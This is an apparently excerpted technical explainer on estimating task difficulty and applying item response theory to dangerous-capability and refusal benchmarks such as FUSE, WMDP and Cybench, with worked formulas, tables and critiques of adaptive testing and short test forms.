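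Defining a "hard" task as one that models fail is also circular, because the task's difficulty then can't explain why a model failed. The same high failure rate could occur because the task requires a rare skill, has a wrong answer key, lacks a tool the models need, or triggers refusals in all of them. Park and colleagues preferred the Korean error rates partly because those rates measure difficulty on people, independently of the models.

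Difficulty scores calculated from models' results can still be useful for prediction. Ten older models' results might show which tasks a new model will fail, but not why. A developer who wants to argue that a model is safe needs to know why, since an attacker can supply a missing tool much more easily than a missing skill.

### Difficulty from the task itself

A different approach is to rate what a task demands before any model attempts it. ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including attention, logical reasoning and several fields of knowledge. A language model uses the rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 on each demand. For each demand, the method then estimates the level at which an AI model's success rate falls to 50%, which gives the model a profile instead of a single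 score.

Rating the demands of each question with rubrics can avoid this circularity. If a model fails a question that needs level 4 in logical reasoning, and it usually fails above level 2, the tester has a possible explanation and can check it on other questions. But the explanation can only involve demands that the rubrics include. The rubrics are for written questions, so a tester would need new ones for the hands-on skill that OpenAI considers a main bottleneck for novices in biology.

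Other methods learn to predict difficulty from a task's text. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used results from 172 models on 22 datasets. They used a small language model to turn each question's text into a list of numbers, then trained a predictor to estimate the question's difficulty from that list. The estimates worked about as well as difficulties calculated from the models' results. Truong and colleagues suggest that a question may be hard because little similar text appeared in the training data, but they left testing this to later work. If they are right, a hazardous question could be hard for a model because developers had filtered the subject out of its training data, even if a graduate student would find it easy.

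It is harder to judge a task's difficulty from its text alone when a model has to work through many steps. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predicted whether models would succeed on tasks from four coding benchmarks, adding to the text the correct solution, the tests that check it, and the surrounding code. They scored their predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. On one of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, the extra material raised AUC from 0.79 to 0.85.

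For two of the tests, Ge and colleagues also tried predicting results on a test that the predictor had never seen.

| Test | Trained on other tasks from the same test | Trained only on other tests | Difficulty calculated from actual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| GSO | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The figures in the middle column are better than those from a simple baseline that used only each model's average success rate, but Ge and colleagues describe difficulty estimates for a new test as only a coarse first guess. This would apply to many hazard tests, because their tasks are new and private. The method assigns a difficulty even to tasks that no model has solved, but the predictor learned from other models' results, so its estimate for a task well beyond anything in those results is an extrapolation.

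### Hard for whom?

The right measure of difficulty depends on the threat model. If the AI system carries out a cyberattack by itself, the relevant measure is its success rate. Expert completion time is then a helpful scale, because it shows how much skilled labor the system could replace. If the system advises a person who does the work, as in most biological threat models, the relevant difficulty is how often that person would fail without help.

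If a novice almost always fails some step of a project, a model that gets them through it adds a great deal, even if specialists consider the step routine. Expert completion time can hide such steps. A trained technician might need 20 minutes for a procedure that a beginner gets wrong for weeks, because the skill comes from practice. A test that ranked tasks by expert time would put this procedure among the easiest, and a tester might judge a model safe even though it was good at teaching it. Difficulty for AI models can also mislead, since a novice may not need help with a task that models fail.

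For a threat model about novices, the best measure of difficulty is therefore the success rate of actual novices who have internet access but no AI system. Researchers can get this rate from the comparison group in an uplift trial if they record results for each step and not only for the whole project. First-solve times and professionals' completion times are better measures when the attacker is a skilled team.

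The main drawback is that this method needs many participants. Researchers need about 60 people in the comparison group to estimate a success rate near 20% to within ten percentage points. That many may be hard to find when the threat model is about expert virologists, given that SecureBio had only 36. Researchers also have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work.

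## How does item response theory place models and tasks on one scale?

Pass rates and average scores both depend on which models attempted which tasks. Item response theory (IRT) tries to separate model ability from task difficulty. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task, or item, a difficulty, b, on the same scale, and predicts success from the difference between them. Psychologists developed the method for exams, and the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published its simplest version in 1960. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) argues that AI benchmarks are tests in the same sense, so the same mathematics applies.

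### The formulas

In Rasch's version, also called the one-parameter model, the chance that a model succeeds on an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where exp(x) means e to the power x. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7, whatever the item.

The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises around the item's difficulty:

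P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

METR's time-horizon curve has this form, where θ is the logarithm of the horizon, b is the logarithm of human completion time, and a is the same for every task.

The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor, c, for items that a model can get right by luck:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Writing L for the logistic part, 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), gives P = c + (1 − c)L. With a floor of 25%, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time, halfway between the floor and 100%.

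The table applies the three formulas to an easy item with b = −1.39 and a hard one with b = 2.64.

| Formula | Easy item, θ = 0 | Hard item, θ = 0 | Easy item, θ = 2 | Hard item, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 80% | 7% | 97% | 35% |
| Two-parameter, a = 2 | 94% | 0.5% | 99.9% | 22% |
| Three-parameter, a = 1, c = 0.25 | 85% | 30% | 98% | 51% |

*Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth parameter, which caps the success rate that even a very able model can reach. This would suit a question whose answer key may be wrong, or a hacking task whose test environment sometimes crashes.

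### Fitting the formulas to a response matrix

Researchers observe only the ones and zeros in the response matrix, so they have to estimate the abilities and the item properties together, looking for the values that make the observed matrix most probable. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) alternates between two steps. It holds the items' properties fixed and adjusts each model's ability, then holds the abilities fixed and adjusts each item's properties, and repeats until the values settle. In the Rasch model, an AI model's θ goes up if it has solved more items than its current θ predicts, and an item's b goes down if more models have solved it than its current b predicts.

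Estimating every model's ability separately in this way biases the item difficulties somewhat, though Truong and Koyejo consider the bias small for tests with more than 100 items. On shorter tests, researchers usually assume the abilities follow a bell curve and average over it while estimating the items' parameters, then hold those parameters fixed to estimate each model's ability.

The matrix determines only differences between abilities and difficulties. If we add 5 to every ability and every difficulty, the predicted success rates stay the same. In the two-parameter model, we could also double all the abilities and difficulties and halve the discriminations without changing them. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit, and they often set the average ability to zero. A model with an ability of 1.2 is then 1.2 units above the average of the models in the sample, but this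 doesn't indicate how close it is to being dangerous.

A different problem arises when a model solves every item, because a higher θ always fits its results better and the best estimate is infinite. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench would cause this problem. The difficulty estimate is also infinite for an item that no model solves. Researchers can get finite estimates by assuming in advance that extreme abilities and difficulties are unlikely, but the estimates then depend heavily on that assumption.

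Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, had to deal with such items. They gave 12 commercial models 3,773 four-choice questions in biology and chemistry, and used the three-parameter formula with a = 1 and c = 0.25 throughout. They calculated each question's difficulty from p, the share of the models that answered it correctly:

b = ln((1 − p) / (p − 0.25))

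A question with p = 85% gets b = −1.39 and one with p = 30% gets b = 2.64, the two values in the table above. The formula gives no finite b when p is 25% or less, so Jin and colleagues replace such rates with 25.1%, which gives b = 6.6. Using 25.01% instead would have given b = 8.9. With only 12 models, b also jumps from 2.1 for a question that four models answered correctly to 6.6 for one that three answered correctly.

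### Information and standard errors

Some items reveal more about a model's ability than others. Fisher information measures how much one result narrows down θ. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

which is largest when P is 50%. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the items. A 95% interval runs about two standard errors either way.

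The next table shows how many items of equal difficulty a tester would need for a standard error of 0.3 under the Rasch model.

| Difficulty of the items | Chance of success | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal to the model's ability | 50% | 0.250 | 45 |
| 2 units above it | 12% | 0.105 | 106 |
| 4 units above it | 2% | 0.018 | about 630 |

If a model has a 2% chance of passing an item, a failure is expected and barely changes the estimate of the model's ability. A success would change it a lot but rarely happens. Items far below the model's ability are uninformative for the same reason, since the model almost always passes them.

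A guessing floor reduces the information further, because a right answer may be luck. For a model with θ = 0, a floor of 25% cuts the easy item's information (b = −1.39) from 0.16 to 0.11. It cuts the hard item's (b = 2.64) from 0.062 to 0.010, a reduction to about a sixth. Multiple-choice questions are therefore a particularly poor way to measure a model on material that is too hard for it.

Testers can use far fewer items if they give each model the ones that are most informative about it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built a system that updates its estimate of θ after every answer, picks the next item at random from the five most informative ones left, and stops once the standard error is small enough. On HellaSwag, a 5,600-item test of common-sense reasoning, the system needed about 41 items per model, and its ability estimates differed from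 the whole-test estimates by an average of 0.157 units.

This efficiency is a drawback for an inability argument, because an adaptive test mostly avoids items that the model will probably fail. A developer who wants to show that a model fails the hardest tasks would have to add them to the test.

### Keeping test versions comparable

Developers replace test items when they leak or become too easy. If researchers fit IRT separately to the old and new versions, the two sets of abilities are on different scales. For example, if they set the average ability to zero each time and the second group of models is stronger, an unchanged model that took both tests would appear to have got worse.

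The usual solution is to keep some items, called anchors, in both versions. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the old fit, and −2.5, −0.5 and 1.5 in the new one. The items are the same, so the scale must have changed. Halving each new value and adding 0.25 gives the old one. The same conversion applies to abilities, so a model at 1.5 on the new scale is at 1.0 on the old one.

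Models that attempt both sets of items can also be used to put those items on one scale. Li and colleagues divided each benchmark into blocks of at least 100 items and fitted each block separately. Because every model had answered every item, they could then use the models to put the blocks on one scale.

This works only if the anchors are as hard for the new models as they were for the old ones. If the anchors have leaked into the new models' training data, those models will score higher on them than they should, and their estimated abilities will be too high. Jin and colleagues plan to keep anchors when they replace questions, but have so far checked the procedure only on synthetic data.

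### Does IRT give more credit for hard items?

If two AI models take the same test, the Rasch and two-parameter IRT models give no extra credit for difficulty, and the three-parameter model gives less credit for hard items. Yet people often recommend IRT on the ground that it gives more credit for solving a hard item than an easy one. Jin and colleagues, for example, prefer θ to raw accuracy partly because it "weights items by calibrated difficulty". *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which uses the two-parameter model, lists as an advantage that correct answers to difficult and easy items affect the ability estimate differently.

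To see why, write x = 1 for a success and x = 0 for a failure. With the item properties fixed, the most probable θ is the one at which

the sum over all items of w × (x − P) = 0

Each item thus contributes the gap between the actual and expected result, multiplied by a weight w. The calculus gives w = P′ / (P(1 − P)), where P′ is the slope of the item's curve at θ. In the three-parameter model, P′ = a(1 − c)L(1 − L) and 1 − P = (1 − c)(1 − L). Dividing and cancelling leaves

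w = a × L / P

With no guessing floor, L and P are equal, so w = a. In the Rasch model a is 1 for every item, so w = 1.

Under the Rasch model, the estimate is the θ at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number, so it depends only on the total. Models A and B from the earlier example each solved six of ten tasks, so they get the same θ, even though Model B solved the two hardest. Truong and Koyejo prove that the total score contains all the information about ability in the Rasch model.

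People probably believe in extra credit because they look only at successes. For an AI model with θ = 0 under the Rasch model, the table shows the amount by which a result pushes the estimate up or down, w × (x − P).

| | Easy item (b = −1.39) | Hard item (b = 2.64) |
|---|---|---|
| Push from a success | +0.20 | +0.93 |
| Push from a failure | −0.80 | −0.07 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

Solving the hard item pushes the estimate up more than solving the easy one, but failing the easy item also pushes it down more. If every model takes both items, a model that solves only the hard one gets a net upward push of 0.93 − 0.80 = 0.13, the same as a model that solves only the easy one (0.20 − 0.07 = 0.13).

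Difficulty does affect θ when models take different items. A model that solves five of ten hard tasks gets a higher θ than one that solves five of ten easy tasks. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* selects different items for different models, so its statement is correct in that setting.

The two-parameter model weights each item by its discrimination, a, regardless of difficulty, so an item with a = 2 counts twice as much as one with a = 1. This weighting can change how models rank. Li and colleagues found that between 23% and 31% of the models they ranked moved by more than ten places when they used θ instead of accuracy, although ten places is a small move in a ranking of more than 3,000 models.

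Weighting items by discrimination can be a disadvantage for safety. An item has high discrimination if the models that solve it are also the ones that do well on the rest of the test. Suppose an item tests a rare laboratory skill that has little to do with general ability in biology. Its discrimination will be low, so it will hardly affect θ, even if a harmful project depends on that skill.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to allow items different weights. Rasch's followers argue that items with different discriminations don't measure the same thing, so a tester should discard the ones that don't fit. Others would keep them and estimate the discrimination, *a*, for each item. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), whose senior authors work at AISI, tested the assumption of equal discrimination on eight safety benchmarks, mostly of refusals,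 and rejected it on all eight.

### A guessing floor reverses the supposed credit

With a guessing floor, the weight a × L/P depends on difficulty, and it is lower for harder items. For a = 1, c = 0.25 and θ = 0, the calculation for the two items is:

| | Easy item (b = −1.39) | Hard item (b = 2.64) |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.80 | 0.067 |
| P = 0.25 + 0.75 × L | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Weight, L / P | 0.94 | 0.22 |

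A correct answer to the easy question counts more than four times as much as a correct answer to the hard one because, under the formula, a correct answer to the hard question is more likely to be a guess. If the model knows the answer with probability L and otherwise guesses with a 25% chance of being right, L/P is the chance that a correct answer came from knowledge. This chance is 94% for the easy question and 22% for the hard one.

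Adding a guessing floor can change how models rank. Suppose the ten tasks Models A and B attempted were four-choice questions, with difficulties evenly spaced from −2.25 to 2.25 and a = 1. Without a guessing floor, both models have θ = 0.59. With a floor of 25%, θ is 0.29 for Model A and −0.53 for Model B. Model B ranks lower because its successes included the two hardest questions. With only ten questions, the standard error is about one unit, so a tester shouldn't read much into the difference.

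Jin and colleagues' ability estimates work this way, since they use a floor of 25% for every question. Two models with the same total can get different values of θ, as they say, but in their formula the model that answers harder questions correctly gets the lower value. For a model at θ = 0, a question with the maximum difficulty of 6.6 has a weight of about 0.005, so getting it right has almost no effect on the estimate.

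Treating such successes as luck is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, but not for most hacking tasks, because a model can't guess a long random flag. Fitting a guessing floor to those tasks would discount the most alarming results. If a model captures the flag on a task far above its apparent ability, the tester should find out how.

### What IRT adds to an average

An ability estimate therefore reduces an AI model's results to one number, as an average score does. Under the Rasch model, the estimate leaves out the same differences in results as the average, while under the two-parameter model it reflects some of them.

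The Rasch model is useful because it adds an expected success rate for each item. The table gives these rates for Models A and B, with θ = 0.59 and the same evenly spaced difficulties.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 94% | 91% | 86% | 79% | 70% | 58% | 46% | 34% | 24% | 16% |
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
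| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Model A's results follow the expected rates closely. Model B solved both task 9 and task 10, which had a 4% chance of happening. Overall, a model with this ability is about 55 times as likely to produce Model A's results as Model B's. A tester would therefore want to read Model B's transcripts.

The same comparison works for groups of items. Suppose a model's overall θ gives it a 70% chance on each of ten questions about troubleshooting experiments, but it answers only two correctly. If the results are independent, a model with a true success rate of 70% would get two or fewer right about once in 600 tests, so the low score is evidence of a specific weakness in troubleshooting. Without the 70% prediction, the score would not show this, because the questions might have been hard.

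However, an expected rate is only as accurate as the estimate of the task's difficulty. If no model has solved a task, its estimated difficulty is largely an assumption, so the expected rate is too.

### The assumptions, and how agent tasks strain them

IRT in this form assumes that a single ability explains the results on all the items. As *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out, the two-parameter model then predicts that an AI model with a higher θ has a better chance on every item. But an agent task (one in which the AI system works through many steps with tools) may require searching code, writing an exploit and keeping track of a long plan. One AI model can be better at searching code and another at keeping track of the plan. The paper applies a method that adds a term for how well each AI model and item match, so the same AI model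 doesn't have to have the best chance on every item.

IRT also assumes that items are independent once we know the model's ability, so that its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. Agent tasks often violate this because later stages depend on earlier ones. A model that gets stuck at the third of the 16 stages in an ExploitBench task may fail the remaining 13 without attempting them. Treating these as 13 separate failures underestimates the model's ability and overstates the precision of the estimate. In the extreme case, where all 16 stages always succeed or fail together, the true standard error is four times the calculated one.

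Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent either. As GPT-5's results on METR's tasks showed, a predicted success rate of 50% may mean that the model can do some of the tasks and not others, rather than that it has an even chance on each attempt. Running one task ten times gives much less information about θ than running ten different tasks.

Related AI models cause a similar problem for difficulty estimates. Five versions of Claude may share much of their training data, so their failures on an item are not five separate pieces of evidence that the item is hard. Takayama and Shimizu note that querying the same model again reduces noise but doesn't add an independent test-taker.

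Finally, each item's properties have to stay the same for every model and on every occasion. An agent task's properties depend on the whole setup, including the tools, the time limit and the computing budget. If one model gets 2.5 million tokens and another gets 100 million, they are effectively taking different items, and part of the difference in their θ will come from the budget. An item also becomes easier once its solution is public, but only for models trained after that. Testers can limit these problems by using the same setup for every model and recording it with the results. They would then be measuring ability in that setup, which may differ from the ability an attacker could get from the model.

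### Models with several abilities

If one ability isn't enough, IRT can give each AI model several. Truong and Koyejo use a formula in which the abilities add up. With two of them it is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + z)))

where a₁ and a₂ set how much the item depends on each ability, and z sets how easy it is overall. Some items may depend almost entirely on the first ability and others on the second. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three abilities fitted their eight safety benchmarks better than one.

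This kind of formula is compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. That is plausible when there are different ways to solve a problem. For example, a model that doesn't remember a fact about a piece of software might work it out from the code.

In a non-compensatory formula, the model has to succeed at each part of the task, so the chances multiply:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₂ − b₂)))

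The table compares the two formulas for a hypothetical attack that requires finding a flaw and then writing an exploit for it. With a₁ = a₂ = 1, z = −1.1 and b₁ = b₂ = 0, each formula gives a model with both abilities at zero a 25% chance of success.

| Ability to find flaws | Ability to write exploits | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | −3 | 25% | 5% |
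| 6 | −3 | 87% | 5% |

A model that can hardly write exploits becomes a serious threat under the compensatory formula if it is good enough at finding flaws. Under the non-compensatory formula, its chance of success stays below 5% no matter how good it gets at finding flaws, unless it improves at writing exploits or someone else writes them.

The choice of formula matters most for a model with one outstanding strength and one serious weakness. Choosing is hard when testers have only whole-task results, because a failure doesn't show which part went wrong. If most of the tested models are about as good at one part as at the other, the two formulas will fit their results about equally well. Testers can avoid much of this uncertainty by scoring each part separately. They can also give the model a working solution to the first part, so that failing there doesn't hide how well it does on the second.

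## What has IRT found on hazard tests, and can it be trusted with so few models?

IRT comes from exams that thousands of people take. Hazard tests have results from a few dozen AI models at best, and FUSE, Jin and colleagues' framework, has results from 12. The models can still be ranked because each one answers thousands of questions, but there are far too few of them to estimate precisely how hard a particular question is. The uncertainty is greatest for the hardest questions.

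### FUSE's knowledge test

FUSE separately measures how much a model knows about dangerous biology and chemistry, whether it keeps refusing when a user pushes for forbidden help, and how usable its answers are when it complies. Only the knowledge test uses IRT. Its 1,938 biology questions and 1,835 chemistry questions come from two published science question sets and a Chinese college entrance exam. The 12 models tested range from GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) to DeepSeek V4 Pro (August 2026). Jin and colleagues fixed the discrimination at 1 for every question because 12 models are too few to estimate it separately for each of the 3,773 questions.

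The table gives each model's θ in both subjects, with zero as the average, and the share of questions it answered correctly.

| Model | θ, biology | θ, chemistry | All 3,773 questions | 304 hazard-specific | 138 enabling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.59 | 1.21 | 84.0% | 78.0% | 71.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 82.2% | 75.7% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.20 | 0.82 | 82.0% | 78.6% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.82 | 0.45 | 79.6% | 79.3% | 78.3% |
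| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.53 | 0.37 | 78.6% | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.37 | 1.11 | 78.5% | 73.7% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 78.1% | 74.0% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.29 | 0.56 | 77.0% | 73.7% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 76.9% | 72.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | −1.77 | −0.45 | 68.1% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −1.22 | −1.20 | 67.5% | 60.2% | 50.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.05 | −4.09 | 55.6% | 53.6% | 50.0% |

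The models' abilities (θ) span 3.6 units in biology and 5.3 in chemistry, with standard errors between 0.09 and 0.16. IRT added almost nothing to the ranking within each subject, because θ orders the models almost exactly as plain accuracy does. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.986 in biology and 1.000 in chemistry.

IRT does help compare results between subjects. Opus 4.8 answered about 78% of biology questions and 79% of chemistry questions correctly, but its θ is −0.37 in biology and 1.11 in chemistry, because the other models did worse in chemistry. A regulator who looked only at the percentages would miss that Opus 4.8 stands out in chemistry and is below average in biology.

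The biology figure may not reflect knowledge alone. FUSE counts an empty reply as a wrong answer, so a filter that blocks a question lowers θ just as ignorance would. Opus 4.8 scored six points lower than the older Opus 4.5 in biology but higher in chemistry. A filter is a plausible explanation, since 79% of Opus 4.8's turns were empty in FUSE's conversations about dangerous requests. But Opus 4.5's turns were empty equally often, so a filter would explain the biology gap only if it blocked more ordinary biology questions for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.5.

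### The hazard-specific questions

Most of FUSE's questions cover ordinary science. With a language model's help, Jin and colleagues classified 3,469 of them as prerequisite knowledge and 304 as specific to a hazard. They classified 138 of those 304 as enabling harm or bearing on it directly.

They then checked whether the 304 hazardous questions rank the models in the same order as the whole test, using accuracy rather than θ. The rank correlation was 0.93. Eleven of the 12 models scored lower on these questions than on the whole test, by up to 7.3 points, while GPT-4o scored 1.3 points higher.

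The three oldest models take the bottom three places on both lists, and without them the correlation falls from 0.93 to about 0.82. The top four models are in nearly the opposite order on the two lists, with DeepSeek V4 Pro moving from fourth to first. Their scores are close together, and a score on 304 questions has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so this reversal could easily be due to chance.

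On the 138 enabling questions, the correlation with the full test falls to about 0.83, and the drops in accuracy are larger. Kimi K3 loses 14.8 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro loses 1.3. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about four points, which is too small to explain the gap between those two drops. A developer arguing that Kimi K3 lacks hazardous knowledge would get a much lower score from these questions than from the full test.

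The 304 questions also cover a narrow range of subjects. Chemistry accounts for 265 of them, so the check provides little evidence about biology. By topic, 137 concern chemical safety, 108 toxicology and 32 biosafety, which leaves 27 for everything else. Six of FUSE's 18 subject categories, including genetic engineering and production, have no knowledge questions, so θ does not measure what a model knows about those subjects.

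### Why the hardest questions have the least reliable difficulties

FUSE calculates a question's difficulty from its pass rate, so with 12 models there are only a few possible values.

| Models that answered correctly | 12 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, b | −6.6 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 6.6 |

A question that three of the 12 models answered correctly gets the same difficulty as one that none did. Blind guessing would get three right on average, so at or below that level the pass rate can't distinguish a hard question from a nearly impossible one.

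Lucky guesses can also make a question look easier than it is. Suppose none of the 12 models knows an answer and each guesses independently. If three or fewer guess right (a 65% chance), the question is correctly placed at the top of the scale. If exactly four do (19%), it gets b = 2.1, and if five or more do (16%), it gets b = 1.3 or less. About a third of the questions that no model can answer would therefore look like questions on which GPT-5.5 has a fair chance. Real models often fall for the same wrong option instead of guessing independently, which would change these odds but wouldn't make the true difficulty easier to recover.

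These errors have little effect on the models' ranking because they mostly average out over nearly 2,000 questions per subject. When Jin and colleagues recalculated the difficulties with each model left out in turn, the rankings barely changed. They estimate that sampling error in the pass rates typically adds 0.03 to 0.04 units of uncertainty, rising to 0.19 at the clipped end of the scale. Each θ is estimated from thousands of answers, but each b from only 12. Inability arguments often need b to identify which questions are hard enough for a failure to be informative.

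### WMDP, Cybench and the refusal benchmarks

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter IRT model to WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, using results from 29 models. They treat WMDP as a safety benchmark, so a wrong answer counts as a success and θ stands for safety. A question is therefore "difficult" if most models answer it correctly.

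This coding gives a high safety rating to any model too weak to know biology. It also fits the two-parameter formula badly. In the formula, the rate of "safe" answers can rise to 100%, but a model that knows nothing still guesses a quarter of the answers right, so the rate should level off near 75%. The fit can still rank models sensibly, but its difficulty and discrimination estimates are harder to interpret.

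In cybersecurity, Liu and colleagues fitted IRT to Cybench, but they had to leave out the tasks that no model solved. FUSE has a cyber pilot with 75 multiple-choice questions. All three models in it scored above 98%, so Jin and colleagues reported plain accuracy instead of attempting an IRT fit.

The largest study, by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, tested the behavior of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Five of the benchmarks consist of requests that a model should refuse, and the other three test whether it answers harmless requests, handles harm in a medical context, and tells the truth. A refusal counts as a success on the first five, so a difficult item is a request that models tend to comply with, whether or not they could carry it out well.

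The researchers call the study's three underlying abilities refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, which together explain 77% of the variation in the models' abilities across the benchmarks. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on the two kinds of benchmark are negatively correlated (−0.67 to −0.77). Averaging all eight benchmarks would partly cancel out these differences. A single "biology" score on a hazard test could likewise combine skills that don't rise together.

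IRT can also make models look further apart than the evidence justifies, because it turns small differences between near-perfect scores, which rest on very few failures, into large differences in θ. On a 1,000-item set of hostile dialogues from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, and Spagliardi and colleagues count it as an advantage that θ still separated them, from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models with scores of 95.7% and 99.9% can differ by nearly five units, but converting those scores to log-odds (the logarithm of successes divided by failures) already gives a gap of 3.8 units. The better model gave one unsafe answer, and four more would have cut its log-odds by 1.6.

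### What short tests save, and which items they lose

Much of the interest in IRT comes from its potential to shorten tests. If a few items carry most of the information about a model, a tester can skip the rest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed about ten adaptively chosen items to estimate a model's score on three of their refusal benchmarks, 97% to 99% fewer than in the full benchmarks. The error was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. This advantage shrank quickly as the tests got longer, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

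Spagliardi and colleagues judged short tests by how closely their rankings of ten held-out models matched the full test's. The table shows how many adaptively chosen items a short test needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlation that the same number of randomly chosen items gave.

| Test | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with random items |
|---|---|---|---|
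| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |

On WMDP, adaptive testing cut the number of questions by 94%, but 78 random questions ranked the models nearly as well. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while adaptive selection had reached only 0.82 when the researchers stopped at 3,000 questions.

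Testers may need even fewer items when they pool data from many subjects. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected results from 65 models on 109,564 items. Their version of IRT used a new model's answers to 16 items to predict its scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error below seven percentage points. This is a good result for general ability, but a low average error can hide a large error on one task, and a hazard evaluation may be about that task.

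None of these short tests would reliably keep the rare hard items. Researchers usually begin by discarding items on which every model gives the same result, since those can't help rank the models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped 188 items for this reason or because they had no answers. Spagliardi and colleagues drop items whose variance across models is 0.01 or less, which with 29 to 82 models removes only the items on which all models agree. On a capability test, this rule would remove every task that no model can yet do.

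Selecting items by information removes many more items. An item that models solve 2% of the time would need about 3.6 times the discrimination of one they solve half the time to provide as much information.

Cost makes this worse for agent tasks. To save money, Krumdick and colleagues divided each item's information by the number of tokens it uses, which cut the tokens needed for the same accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000. This is sensible for the ordinary benchmark questions in their data. On a cyber test, the same rule would favor short exercises over an eight-hour simulated attack, even though the attack may be much closer to the threat model.

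Testers can spread the selection across the difficulty range. Spagliardi and colleagues sorted items into four difficulty groups and picked from each in turn. With 78 WMDP questions, the correlation was 0.87, compared with 0.85 for the same method without the groups, so covering the whole range need not make the ranking worse. But the hardest group on WMDP would contain around 300 questions, and the method still picks the most informative ones within it.

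Random selection can also leave out important questions. If ten of WMDP's 1,273 questions concerned a step that mattered for the risk, a random sample of 78 would miss all ten about half the time. A developer who uses a short test for routine checks has to add such questions by hand and report them separately.

### How well do item estimates hold up?

A simulation study from July 2026 tested how well IRT works on AI benchmarks, which have far more items than test-takers. The researchers set the true abilities and difficulties themselves, so they could measure the error in the estimates. They based the simulated data on six widely used benchmarks and compared four ways of fitting IRT under 18,000 combinations of conditions. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few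 models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

In practice, studies often have few models, and the models' abilities often don't follow a bell curve. Spagliardi and colleagues used variational inference, one of the faster methods, with 29 models for WMDP and SafetyBench. They held out ten for testing, so in those trials they estimated each item's properties from only 19. In FUSE's chemistry results, 11 models have abilities between −1.2 and 1.2, while GPT-3.5 Turbo is at −4.09.

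Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how repeatable their item estimates were by splitting their models at random into two halves and fitting IRT to each half separately. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked the same items in the other. Most of the items' high discrimination was due to chance. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, they kept only 28% of it in the other half, averaged over ten splits. On HarmBench they kept 38%.

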